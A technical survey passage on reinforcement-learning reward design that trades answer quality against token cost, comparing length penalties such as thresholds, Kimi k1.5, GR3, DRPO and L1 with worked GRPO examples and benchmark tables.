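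Suppose a reward model's score is $q + bL$, where $q$ is the quality of the answer, $L$ its length and $b$ the unearned bonus per token. With a token penalty, the total is

$$q + (b - \lambda)L.$$

If $b$ is 0.0003 and $\lambda$ is 0.0001, the policy still gains 0.0002 for every token of padding, because the penalty only partly offsets the reward model's bias toward length. With one of the newer reward models that penalize verbosity, $b$ is negative and the total penalty per token is larger than $\lambda$. $\lambda$ has the effect the designer intended only when $b$ is close to zero, so it makes sense to measure and remove the bias before setting $\lambda$.

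Adding a length penalty to a preference reward can also change answers in ways that measuring their length won't detect. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on a preference reward minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Neither change appeared without the penalty. However, the penalties were extremely large. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, 4 points is the gap at which people prefer one answer 98% of the time, so even under the smaller penalty, an extra 100 tokens had to improve the answer by more than that gap to raise the total reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a harsh penalty can do damage, but weaker evidence about moderate ones.

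### Length-controlled win rates

Length bias in the judge also distorts evaluation and puts a model trained to be brief at a disadvantage. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. Asking the baseline model to be concise cut its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 22.9%, and asking for detail raised it to 64.3%.

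Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{\text{std}(\Delta L)} + \psi\gamma_x\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fitted weights. Setting $\Delta L$ to zero estimates the win rate if both answers had been equally long. The range of win rates from concise to detailed shrank to 41.9–51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The length-controlled win rate can still be manipulated somewhat, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's between 23% and 29% by changing the lengths it requested.

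For a model trained with a cost term, the length-controlled win rate is fairer than the raw one, but it doesn't reflect how many tokens the model saves. A model that matches the baseline's quality with half the tokens scores about 50%, the same as one that matches it at full length. The average token count therefore has to be reported alongside the win rate.

### When people want the longer answer

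Some of the preference for length is legitimate. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides an answer's appeal into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, the amount of information in the answer. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), a benchmark of chatbot verbosity, that paper found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often favour detailed answers, and sometimes ask for them, so zero correlation between reward and length may be the wrong target.

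The largest recent measurement comes from compar:IA, a French government site where visitors vote between two anonymous models. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that an answer one log unit longer (about 2.7 times as long) won 13.9 percentage points more often. For two otherwise even answers, that is a gap of about 0.57 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Since this benefit grows with the logarithm of length, subtracting a penalty of $\lambda$ per token gives a net score of $0.57\ln L - \lambda L$, which is highest at $L = 0.57/\lambda$, or 570 tokens at $\lambda = 0.001$ and 5,700 at $\lambda = 0.0001$. The estimate is crude because it averages over all kinds of prompts and assumes that length itself caused the extra wins, but it gives the designer of a chat reward a range to start from.

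### What users will give up for speed

There is much less evidence on how people weigh waiting against quality. Chen and colleagues used days when congestion at model providers slowed answers for reasons unrelated to their content. Across 80,205 votes, doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by somewhere between −5.4 and +1.4 points, a range that includes zero. But each doubling lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 points from a base of 23.1%, with most of the drop coming from the slowest fifth of conversations. In 4.4 million replies from everyday ChatGPT use, slower replies also made people less likely to continue. Votes between two answers don't measure the effect of a delay that both share, so preference data can miss this effect entirely.

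Faster delivery can lower ratings. When compar:IA replayed a stored answer almost instantly, the same text won 29% of its decisive votes, compared with 57% when visitors watched the model write it. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before its first word. The 2-second group rated its answers less thoughtful than the other two groups did (5.76 out of 7, against 6.09 and 6.11), and less useful than the 9-second group did. The number of prompts people sent didn't change with the delay.

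*The Generative Energy Arena (GEA)* (Arriaga, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to asking people to weigh an answer's quality against the resources it used, in this case energy. People chose between answers from a large and a small model in the same family. If they chose the large model's answer, the site told them that the other had used less energy and asked whether they would switch, assuming some loss of quality. About 46% did. The sample was only 694 questions, mostly from students on an online course. The site never offered a switch from the small model to the large one, and it didn't show how much energy people would save. None of these studies asked people to choose between a faster answer and a better one when they knew how much longer the better one would take, which is the trade-off a latency term has to quantify.

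### Should raters see the cost?

A designer could include cost in the preference data by showing annotators each answer's delay or price before they choose. Their choices might then reflect that a minute's wait is acceptable for a tax question and far too long for a question about the capital of France, a difference that a single $\lambda$ can't capture. But annotators don't pay for the answers, and the results on delivery suggest that if they sat through real delays, their votes might reward slowness. The reward model would also learn from the prices the annotators saw, so if new hardware halved the cost of a token, the developer would have to collect the comparisons again.

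A separate cost term avoids most of this, because the designer can adjust $\lambda$ without changing the quality reward and can report quality separately. RouteLLM works similarly. It trains a router on human preferences and then applies cost as a threshold. GR3 also keeps length outside the reward model in its chat experiments, but it rescales the reward instead of subtracting a penalty.

Priced comparisons would still be useful for choosing $\lambda$. A developer could keep a debiased reward model $r$ fixed, show a few hundred annotators the stated cost $C$ of each answer, and fit the one unknown in

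$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) - \lambda\,(C_A - C_B)\big).$$

The fitted $\lambda$ would show how much quality annotators would give up for a given saving in cost, and fitting it separately for different kinds of prompt would show whether a single value is enough. The studies above did not try this. People may respond less to stated prices than to real ones, but this method would base $\lambda$ on data instead of a guess.

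## Combining quality and cost in one reward

The training algorithm needs a single number for each answer, so the designer must combine the quality reward and the inference cost in a formula. The formula determines which answers are penalized for their length, and a badly chosen one can train a model to give up early instead of working efficiently.

A group of four answers to one problem is enough to compare the main designs. Two answers are right, at 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. The two wrong answers are a 200-token guess and a 3,800-token failed attempt. The mean length is 2,000 tokens. The quality reward $Q$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

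### Subtracting a penalty from every answer

The simplest design charges every answer in proportion to its length:

$$R = Q - \lambda\,\frac{L}{\bar{L}},$$

where $L$ is the answer's length and $\bar{L}$ the group's mean length, so $\lambda$ is the charge for an answer of average length. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the right answers score 0.6 and −0.2, the guess −0.08 and the long failure −1.52. The guess scores higher than the long right answer. GRPO turns those two rewards into advantages of +0.29 and +0.13, so training reinforces the guess about twice as strongly as the longer correct solution.

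A weight of 0.8 is high, and the order in this group flips only above about 0.71, so the obvious remedy is a smaller weight. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) subtracts 0.1 times the answer's length as a fraction of the 4,096-token maximum, so the penalty is never more than a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. Small models trained on mathematics with this penalty wrote shorter answers at about the same accuracy, although RL without a length penalty had already made them more concise.

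A small weight doesn't help when the model gets every attempt wrong. The rewards then differ only because the answers differ in length, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels $\lambda$. If all four answers in the example were wrong, the 200-token guess would get an advantage of +1.24 whether $\lambda$ was 0.8 or 0.0008, which is larger than the +1.00 a right answer gets in an evenly split group with no cost term. Hard problems produce many groups like this, so a subtracted penalty discourages long attempts on the problems that most need them.

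### Charging only above a threshold

*DAPO* (2025), an open-source RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularised a penalty that leaves answers of ordinary length alone. With a hard limit $T$ and a buffer of $C$ tokens below it, the penalty is

$$P(L) = \begin{cases} 0 & L \le T - C \\ \dfrac{(T-C) - L}{C} & T - C < L \le T \\ -1 & L > T. \end{cases}$$

With a limit of 4,000 and a buffer of 1,000, the 3,800-token failure loses 0.8 and the other three answers lose nothing, so the two right answers both score 1. *FLOORA* (2026), which uses its own version of this term to train a model that draws floor plans, notes that the term doesn't reward shorter answers below the threshold. It discourages very long answers but does little about a model that uses 2,000 tokens where 500 would do.

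Designers can base the penalty's threshold on real usage. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) trains a model to write search queries for a library of formal mathematics, and penalizes queries starting at 40 tokens because 90% of distinct human queries are no longer than 37. The penalty reaches its maximum of 0.15, on a reward with a scale of one, at 50 tokens, which is past the 95th percentile. Query lengths vary little, so one threshold suits nearly all of them.

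Mathematics problems vary much more. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with answers cut off at 4,000 tokens and compared it with one trained using ordinary GRPO. The limit was generous for MATH500, a set of mid-level problems, where the average answer shrank from 5,788 tokens to 1,438 and the score barely changed, from 87.2 to 86.5. The same limit was too tight for the 2024 AIME, where the score fell from 41.0 to 32.5.

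### Comparing lengths within a group

The developers of Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, avoided a fixed limit by comparing each answer with others to the same prompt. Li, Lou and colleagues give the term added to the quality reward as

$$S = \begin{cases} 0.5 - u & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \min(0.5 - u,\ 0) & \text{if it is wrong,} \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}},$$

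where $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. With a weight of 1, the example group scores 1.28, 0.72, 0 and −0.5. A right answer can lose at most half a point and a wrong one can't gain anything, so right answers always outscore wrong ones as long as the weight is below 2.

Wrong answers in the longer half of the range are still penalised. In a group with no right answers, the shorter answers score 0 and the longer ones score below 0, and normalisation again turns that difference into a full-sized update that favours shorter wrong answers. Li, Lou and colleagues report that training collapsed when they tried this design, and they attribute the collapse to the penalty on wrong answers. They give no figures for the run, so it is hard to say how much their own set-up contributed.

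### Charging only right answers

A gated penalty avoids this problem because wrong answers pay nothing. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all score 0 and the group has no effect on training. Arora and Zanette use

$$R = Q\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - m}{s}\right)\right),$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the right answers to that prompt, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and $\alpha$ serves as the cost weight. In the example, $m$ is 2,000 and $s$ is 1,000, so at $\alpha = 0.2$ the right answers score 0.95 and 0.85. Because $\sigma$ stays between 0 and 1 and $\alpha$ is below 1, even an extremely long right answer scores higher than any wrong one.

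That upper bound on the penalty matters as much as the gate. Suppose a designer gates the plain penalty, so that $0.8L/\bar{L}$ is subtracted only from the rewards of right answers. The rewards become 0.6, −0.2, 0 and 0, which puts the long right answer last. Its advantage is −1.00, against −0.33 for each wrong answer, so training discourages it three times as strongly as either of them.

*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) penalises only right answers, in proportion to their standardised length $(L-m)/s$, and doesn't use an S-shaped function to limit the penalty. The penalty is still limited because the standardised length can't exceed $\sqrt{k-1}$ among $k$ right answers. For eight right answers this maximum is about 2.6, so a penalty weight below 0.37 keeps all their rewards above zero.

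Giving a bonus to short correct answers also avoids penalizing long ones. LASER, from *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), adds a fixed amount to the reward for correct answers below a target length and leaves the reward for longer correct answers unchanged. A variant, LASER-DE, also gives a bonus to wrong answers that exceed the target length, which rewards the model for persisting with problems it hasn't solved. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a pairwise method in which correct answers get a higher reward for being shorter than other correct answers, while all wrong answers get the same low reward.

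Developers can penalize features of an answer other than its length. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the production model's training reduced the reward for correct answers containing words such as "wait" and "hmm", with larger reductions for answers that contained more of them. Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer contained 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The developers applied the penalty to the version that answers directly but not to the thinking mode, where such words may be part of useful checking.

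### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Li, Lou and colleagues propose Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3), a form of multiplicative rescaling. It multiplies the quality reward by a factor that falls as the answer gets longer:

$$R = Q \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\, L/\bar{L}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward. The example group scores 0.86, 0.67, 0 and 0, so both right answers still score well above both wrong ones.

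The table gives the reward of each answer under each design, with its group-relative advantage in brackets.

| Design | Right, 1,000 tokens | Right, 3,000 tokens | Wrong, 200 tokens | Wrong, 3,800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 1.00 (+1.00) | 1.00 (+1.00) | 0.00 (−1.00) | 0.00 (−1.00) |
| Plain penalty, λ = 0.8 | 0.60 (+1.17) | −0.20 (+0.13) | −0.08 (+0.29) | −1.52 (−1.59) |
| Threshold, 3,000 to 4,000 | 1.00 (+0.93) | 1.00 (+0.93) | 0.00 (−0.40) | −0.80 (−1.46) |
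| Kimi k1.5, weight 1 | 1.28 (+1.33) | 0.72 (+0.51) | 0.00 (−0.55) | −0.50 (−1.29) |
| Plain penalty, gated | 0.60 (+1.67) | −0.20 (−1.00) | 0.00 (−0.33) | 0.00 (−0.33) |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 0.95 (+1.10) | 0.85 (+0.89) | 0.00 (−1.00) | 0.00 (−1.00) |
| GR3, α = 0.33 | 0.86 (+1.23) | 0.67 (+0.74) | 0.00 (−0.98) | 0.00 (−0.98) |

Two short derivations in the GR3 paper explain the pattern. Let $S$ be any score that is higher for shorter answers, and let a bar denote the group mean. GRPO first subtracts the group's mean reward. If the designer adds the length score to the quality reward, this leaves

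$$R - \bar{R} = (Q - \bar{Q}) + \lambda\,(S - \bar{S}).$$

The length part has the same weight $\lambda$ for every answer, right or wrong, and it remains when all the answers have the same quality. If the designer multiplies instead, the result is

$$R - \bar{R} = Q\,(S - \bar{S}) + \bar{S}\,(Q - \bar{Q}) - \mathrm{cov}(Q, S).$$

Expanding the right-hand side gives $QS$ minus its mean, which confirms the formula. The length part is now weighted by the answer's own quality. The guess in the example has an $S$ of 0.97, against a group mean of 0.78. It would get credit for that difference if the rewards were added, but gets none when they are multiplied because its $Q$ is 0. The covariance is the same for every answer in the group, and dividing by the standard deviation afterwards rescales all the advantages equally.

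On checkable problems, where rewards are 0 or 1, GR3's multiplication is equivalent to a gated penalty, which is subtracted only from right answers. Li, Lou and colleagues show that multiplying a right answer's reward of 1 by $S$ is the same as subtracting $1 - S$ from it. A wrong answer's reward stays at 0.

The form of the length penalty may still matter. Arora and Zanette divide by the standard deviation of the lengths, which can be tiny on easy prompts where all the answers are similar. Ten extra tokens on a prompt with a standard deviation of 20 are penalized as much as 1,000 extra tokens on a prompt with a standard deviation of 2,000. GR3 divides by the mean length, which doesn't shrink just because the answers are similar. After 800 training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Arora and Zanette's reward with $\alpha = 0.2$ scored 60.5 on MATH500 with 1,265 tokens, while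 one trained with GR3 scored 88.7 with 2,405. Scores on the harder AIME were much closer, at 41.3 and 44.0.

That comparison probably overstates the weakness of the older design. Arora and Zanette deliberately don't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. When they tested the division, answers shrank rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. They also trained their published models for only 100 steps. Li, Lou and colleagues say all their experiments use the standard GRPO advantage, which includes that division. When they ran Arora and Zanette's reward at $\alpha = 0.01$, MATH500 answers averaged 1,349 tokens, almost the same as at a weight twenty times larger. This would be expected if the division was cancelling $\alpha$ on easy prompts.

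### Rewards from a preference model

Multiplication has a clearer advantage when the quality reward comes from a model of human preference, because such a reward has no natural line between right and wrong at which to put a gate. Li, Lou and colleagues tried gating at several score thresholds, and every version got a lower reward than ordinary GRPO and shortened answers to below the original model's usual length. With multiplication, the length penalty grows smoothly with quality.

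This works only if the rewards are positive. Raw preference scores can be negative, and multiplying −2 by 0.5 gives −1, so making a bad answer longer would raise its score. Li, Lou and colleagues avoid this by comparing each answer with a reference answer to the same prompt and using $Q = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$ are the raw scores of the two answers. On the Bradley–Terry scale, $Q$ is the estimated probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference.

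Li, Lou and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.00133$ in their chat runs, about 250 times smaller than the 0.33 they used for mathematics and code. An answer of average length loses only 0.13% of its reward, but even this small penalty has an effect because $Q$ can't exceed 1. When the new answer and the reference are evenly matched, an answer twice as long as the average needs to raise the raw score by only about 0.003 to offset its extra length. At $Q = 0.99$, it needs about 0.14. At $Q = 0.999$, no improvement is enough, because better quality can raise the reward by at most 0.001 and the extra length lowers it by slightly more. The penalty therefore strongly discourages length only after the model's answers have become clearly better than the reference answers. This may be why answer length in these runs first rose and then fell, a pattern the researchers attribute to the method securing quality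 before it removes waste.

A designer can't reuse $\alpha$ from a mathematics run in a chat run, because the right value depends on how widely the preference scores are spread and how good the reference answers are.

Some systems use both multiplication and subtraction. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to transcribe pages, using a reward built from 34 components. The reward multiplies the content scores by a length factor when the output is much longer or shorter than the reference text, and it also subtracts points when the output is too long. The developers don't subtract points for short outputs because they found that doing so can give an empty output a higher reward than one containing half the page.

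### When a right answer gets a negative advantage

GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so it can discourage some right answers even when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main reason that length penalties reduce accuracy. In their example, a group has three right answers of 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens and three wrong ones. After a length penalty, the right answers score 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2, and the wrong ones score 0. The group's mean is 0.255, so the advantage of the 4,000-token answer falls from +1 to −0.17, and training makes that correct answer less likely.

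The illustration uses Arora and Zanette's formula with $\alpha = 1$, which is outside the range they allow and well above the 0.05 to 0.4 they tested. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the same answer would score 0.68 and have an advantage of about +0.69. Every correct answer under that formula scores at least $1 - \alpha$, and the group's mean can't exceed the fraction of answers that are correct. So at $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct answer can get a negative advantage only if more than 80% of the group's answers are correct, which means at least seven in a group of eight.

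So the effect is mostly confined to problems the model already solves reliably. The designer partly wants long solutions to become less likely on those problems, but this also risks making the model less likely to use the same steps on harder problems, which require them.

Arora and Zanette limit the damage by not dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. When every response in a group is correct, the advantages then shrink along with $\alpha$, so a mild penalty has only a mild effect.

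Li, Chen and colleagues go further and compare right answers only with each other. Their method, Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization (DRPO), increases the probability of each right answer in proportion to a weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{b_i/\kappa}}{\text{mean}_j\; e^{b_j/\kappa}}, \qquad b_i = 1 - \frac{L_i}{L_{\text{cap}}},$$

where the mean is over the right answers, $L_{\text{cap}}$ is the maximum length, and a smaller $\kappa$ means stronger pressure to be brief. These weights come from a small optimisation problem of the same form as RLHF. They describe the distribution over right answers that maximises average brevity minus $\kappa$ times the KL divergence from the model's current right answers. A separate term reduces the probability of wrong answers regardless of length. With a cap of 8,000 tokens, the right answers in the four-answer example get weights of 1.24 and 0.76 at $\kappa =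 0.5$, and 1.85 and 0.15 at $\kappa = 0.1$.

The weights are always positive, so DRPO never directly lowers the probability of a correct answer. It can still do so indirectly, because probabilities sum to 1 and a large increase for the short answer must reduce the probability of other answers.

On four sets of mathematics problems, from grade-school questions to the AIME, DRPO shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 with a 2.6% loss of accuracy. Arora and Zanette's method, which Li, Chen and colleagues retrained in the same setting, shortened answers from 2,975 tokens to 1,841 with a 7.1% loss. On grade-school problems alone, DRPO cut token use by 73% with a 0.6% loss. Li, Chen and colleagues also tried versions of the brevity score that penalize long answers less evenly, which tended to give higher accuracy but longer answers.

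The evidence that decoupling itself explains the gain is weaker than these figures suggest. DRPO builds on the DisCO training algorithm, while the retrained rivals use GRPO or close relatives, so the comparison changes the algorithm as well as the decoupling. Li, Chen and colleagues measured each method against its own version without a length term, which removes differences in starting accuracy but not differences in how much accuracy each algorithm loses when answers get shorter. They also retrained only three of the six rivals and used released models for the others. They capped answers at 8,000 tokens in both training and testing. Li, Lou and colleagues measured an average of about 13,000 tokens on the 2024 AIME for a model of the same family and size with a higher limit, so the cap must have cut off many attempts at the hardest problems.

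### Calibrating GR3

Li, Lou and colleagues prove that no choice of $\alpha$ can keep the advantage of every right answer positive. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so if all the answers are right and their lengths differ, some must be negative. They settle for protecting a typical good answer, one with the best quality reward in the group, $Q_{\max}$, and the average length. Its advantage is not negative if

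$$\frac{Q_{\max}}{1 + \alpha} \ge \bar{R}.$$

They test several values of $\alpha$ early in training and keep the largest that satisfies this condition in at least 99.9% of cases. In the four-answer example, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.38, so the condition holds easily.

It fails whenever every answer earns the maximum and the lengths differ. In a group containing only the right answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, the rewards at $\alpha = 0.33$ average 0.764, while a right answer of the average length, 2,000 tokens, would score 0.752. The GR3 factor is a convex function of length, so its average over different lengths is higher than its value at the average length.

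The training procedure therefore discards groups in which every answer earns the maximum. With rewards of 0 and 1, this loses no information about correctness, because every answer in such a group is correct. But it also removes the length penalty from the prompts that are easiest for the model, where one would expect the most unnecessary length. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in practice, since answers on MATH500 still became much shorter.

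### How well GR3 works

The chat experiments are the most relevant to combining human preference with cost. Li, Lou and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode and used the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. They reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval and scores without length correction on Arena-Hard-Auto. Both benchmarks use a language model as judge.

| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
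|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before RL | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, before RL | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers, while GR3 scored slightly higher at almost the original length. The Arena-Hard-Auto scores are not corrected for length, so if the judge favours long answers, they overstate GRPO's quality and GR3's result is more convincing. With the smaller model, GRPO's length-controlled win rate fell below its starting value, which suggests that much of its apparent gain on Arena-Hard-Auto came from length. The evaluation used no human judges and did not compare GR3 with a debiased reward model plus a separate cost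 term.

The mathematics results also favour GR3 over ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.1 on the 2024 AIME using 7,923 tokens per problem when trained with GR3, and 57.1 using 11,079 tokens when trained with GRPO. The exam has only 30 problems, so the difference in accuracy is less than one problem, although each model attempted every problem 32 times. The token saving is more certain. On MATH500, the average answer fell from 5,006 tokens to 1,764 while the score rose from 92.1 to 94.0.

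Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that GR3 beats GRPO on accuracy because shorter answers concentrate the training signal on the steps that matter. A simpler contributing cause may be that shorter answers are less often cut off at the length limit, which was 16,384 tokens in training and 32,768 in testing.

GR3 makes a small trade-off on code, despite the paper's title, which describes the method as avoiding trade-offs. On two programming benchmarks at 7 billion parameters, GR3 scored slightly below GRPO but used far fewer tokens. It scored 41.6 against 42.4 on LiveCodeBench with 32% fewer tokens, and 70.9 against 71.1 on MultiPL-E with 56% fewer. Many operators would accept those losses for the savings.

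The claim is harder to defend when GR3 is compared with other methods designed to save tokens. The main mathematics comparison used four released models that other groups had trained with their own settings, and two of them produced far fewer tokens than GR3 on the 2024 AIME. One of the two, the 7-billion-parameter DLER model, scored 49.5 with 3,272 tokens, about 40% of GR3's total. That score is lower than GR3's, but it doesn't show that DLER is the worse method, because DLER used so many fewer tokens. Results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model allow a closer comparison, because Li, Lou and colleagues trained it at several values of $\alpha$.

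| 1.5-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 13,054 | 85.6 | 7,138 |
| GR3, α = 0.10 | 43.2 | 10,759 | 88.2 | 3,419 |
| GR3, α = 0.33 | 45.2 | 8,381 | 89.3 | 2,214 |
| GR3, α = 0.50 | 40.5 | 7,923 | 87.1 | 1,705 |
| GR3, α = 1.00 | 34.9 | 6,316 | 83.0 | 848 |
| DLER, released model | 34.3 | 3,839 | 87.2 | 1,783 |

Raising $\alpha$ to 0.33 shortens the model's answers without reducing accuracy. Raising it further, from 0.33 to 1, cuts token use by 25% but lowers the AIME score by about 10 points. At $\alpha = 1$, GR3 only matches DLER's AIME score while using about 65% more tokens. GR3 looks like the better choice for an operator who wants to remove waste without losing accuracy, but an operator who needs very short answers has no good reason to prefer it on this evidence.

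### Charging for each token as the model writes it

All these designs give a single reward after the last token. Pan and colleagues attribute many credit-assignment difficulties to rewards that arrive only at the end. If a model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens and then uses 2,000 more to check its solution, a final length penalty lowers the score of the whole answer, including the 1,000 tokens that solved the problem.

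Charging a fixed amount for each token doesn't solve this by itself, because the charges add up to the same total. What helps is a second model that predicts how much more the answer will cost from any point in the text. The *Length Value Model* is a predictor of this kind. It charges $1 - \gamma$ for each token and discounts later charges by a factor $\gamma$ per token, so the value of a point with $n$ tokens still to come is

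$$V = -(1 - \gamma^{n}).$$

This value is 0 at the end of the answer and approaches −1 when many tokens remain. The training data need no human labels, because the number of tokens remaining at each point can be counted from any finished answer.

The change in $V$ from one token to the next shows which tokens made the answer longer. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9998$ and the model is about 300 tokens from finishing, so $V$ is about −0.06. The model then writes "wait" and begins a check that will bring the remaining length to 1,500 tokens. $V$ drops to about −0.26, which gives that token a penalty of about 0.20. In the published examples, words such as "wait" and "try" tended to coincide with a longer predicted remainder, and words such as "therefore" with a shorter one.

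In RL, the designer would compute separate advantages for quality and length at each token, then add them with a weight on the length term. The discount factor $\gamma$ needs some care because it also determines which tokens add most to the length penalty. At $\gamma = 0.997$, the total penalty is 0.95 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and almost 1 for one of 3,000, so the last 2,000 tokens add only about 0.05. At $\gamma = 0.9998$, the penalties are 0.18 and 0.45. The researchers set $\gamma$ based on the longest answers they expected.

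The same predictor can serve as a shaping reward, which adds reward for each step towards finishing and subtracts it for each step away. Over a complete answer, these rewards sum to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Shaping can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best, but it gives the model no overall incentive to write shorter answers. To save tokens, a designer needs the weighted length advantage instead.

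Nobody has yet shown that this improves training. The *Length Value Model* experiments used the predictor only at inference time, to steer an unchanged model towards tokens with shorter expected continuations. On the 2025 AIME, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 60.0% at 6,595 tokens. With steering, it scored 54.2% at 5,611 tokens, while a version trained by RL with a length penalty scored 51.3% at 5,599. The predictor is evidently useful for controlling length, but it made generation 1.9 times slower in a separate timing test on a smaller model. That slowdown would more than cancel a 15% saving in tokens.

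Using the predictor during training would remove that delay from the finished model. However, GRPO has no component that assigns different advantages to different tokens, so the designer would have to add the predictor and run it on every training answer. The designer would also have to keep updating it, because its predictions depend on the policy that wrote the answers it learned from. As training makes the policy briefer, a fixed predictor would increasingly overestimate the remaining length.

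## Setting the price of a token: budgets and effort levels

Whichever formula joins quality and cost, somebody has to choose the cost weight $\lambda$. In theory, there is a right value. If $J^*(B)$ is the best accuracy any policy can reach with an average of $B$ tokens per answer, the weight that leads to that policy is

$$\lambda = \frac{dJ^*(B)}{dB},$$

the accuracy gained per extra token of budget. Economists call this a shadow price. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, has a separate shadow price for each of three resources: graph edges, interaction steps and tokens.

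However, a designer would need to know this slope before training. LACONIC gives a rough idea of its size. Liu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with several token budgets. Raising the budget from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens lengthened the average test answer by 819 tokens and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 3.2 percentage points, a gain of about 0.00004 correct answers per token. The original model used another 2,700 tokens per answer but scored only 0.8 points higher, less than a tenth of the previous gain per token. The slope also varied by benchmark, from about 0.00002 on OlympiadBench to 0.00005 on the AIME. A modest error in $\lambda$ can therefore change answer length substantially, and a value tuned on one model or mix of problems may not suit another.

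The same researchers tested fixed weights directly, with a budget of 1,000 tokens.

| $\lambda$ | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain GRPO) | 48.40 | 3,484 |
| 0.001 | 46.76 | 3,396 |
| 0.01 | 45.58 | 2,897 |
| 0.05 | 41.53 | 1,528 |
| Adjusted during training | 47.05 | 1,643 |

The weight of 0.001 lowered accuracy by 1.6 points and saved almost no tokens. This may be partly because GRPO cancels $\lambda$ in groups where the answers are all right or all wrong. An adjustable weight can fall to exactly zero, which removes the length penalty in those groups too.

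Designers have found several ways to avoid guessing the token price $\lambda$. They can impose a length limit, vary $\lambda$ with the difficulty of the problem, adjust $\lambda$ during training to meet an average budget, or train one model at several values of $\lambda$ and let the user pick one.

### A limit stated in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user state the length. They took DeepScaleR-1.5B and added an instruction such as "Think for 1,500 tokens" to each training problem, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. If $n$ is the requested length and $L$ the actual one, the reward is

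$$R = Q - \alpha\,|n - L|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003.$$

A right answer that is 1,000 tokens over or under the target gets a reward of 0.7. Wrong answers also get a higher reward the closer they are to the target. This teaches the model to follow the length instruction even on problems it can't solve, though it would be a flaw in a penalty meant to remove waste.

This version, L1-Exact, fills the requested length whether or not the problem needs it. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as an upper limit:

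$$R = Q \times \mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n - L) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big),$$

where clip keeps the value between 0 and 1. At the same $\alpha$, a right answer earns 0.5 if it is exactly at the limit, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens under, 0.2 if it is 1,000 over, and nothing from about 1,667 over. The gradual slope matters for GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of right answers that all overran and all scored zero.

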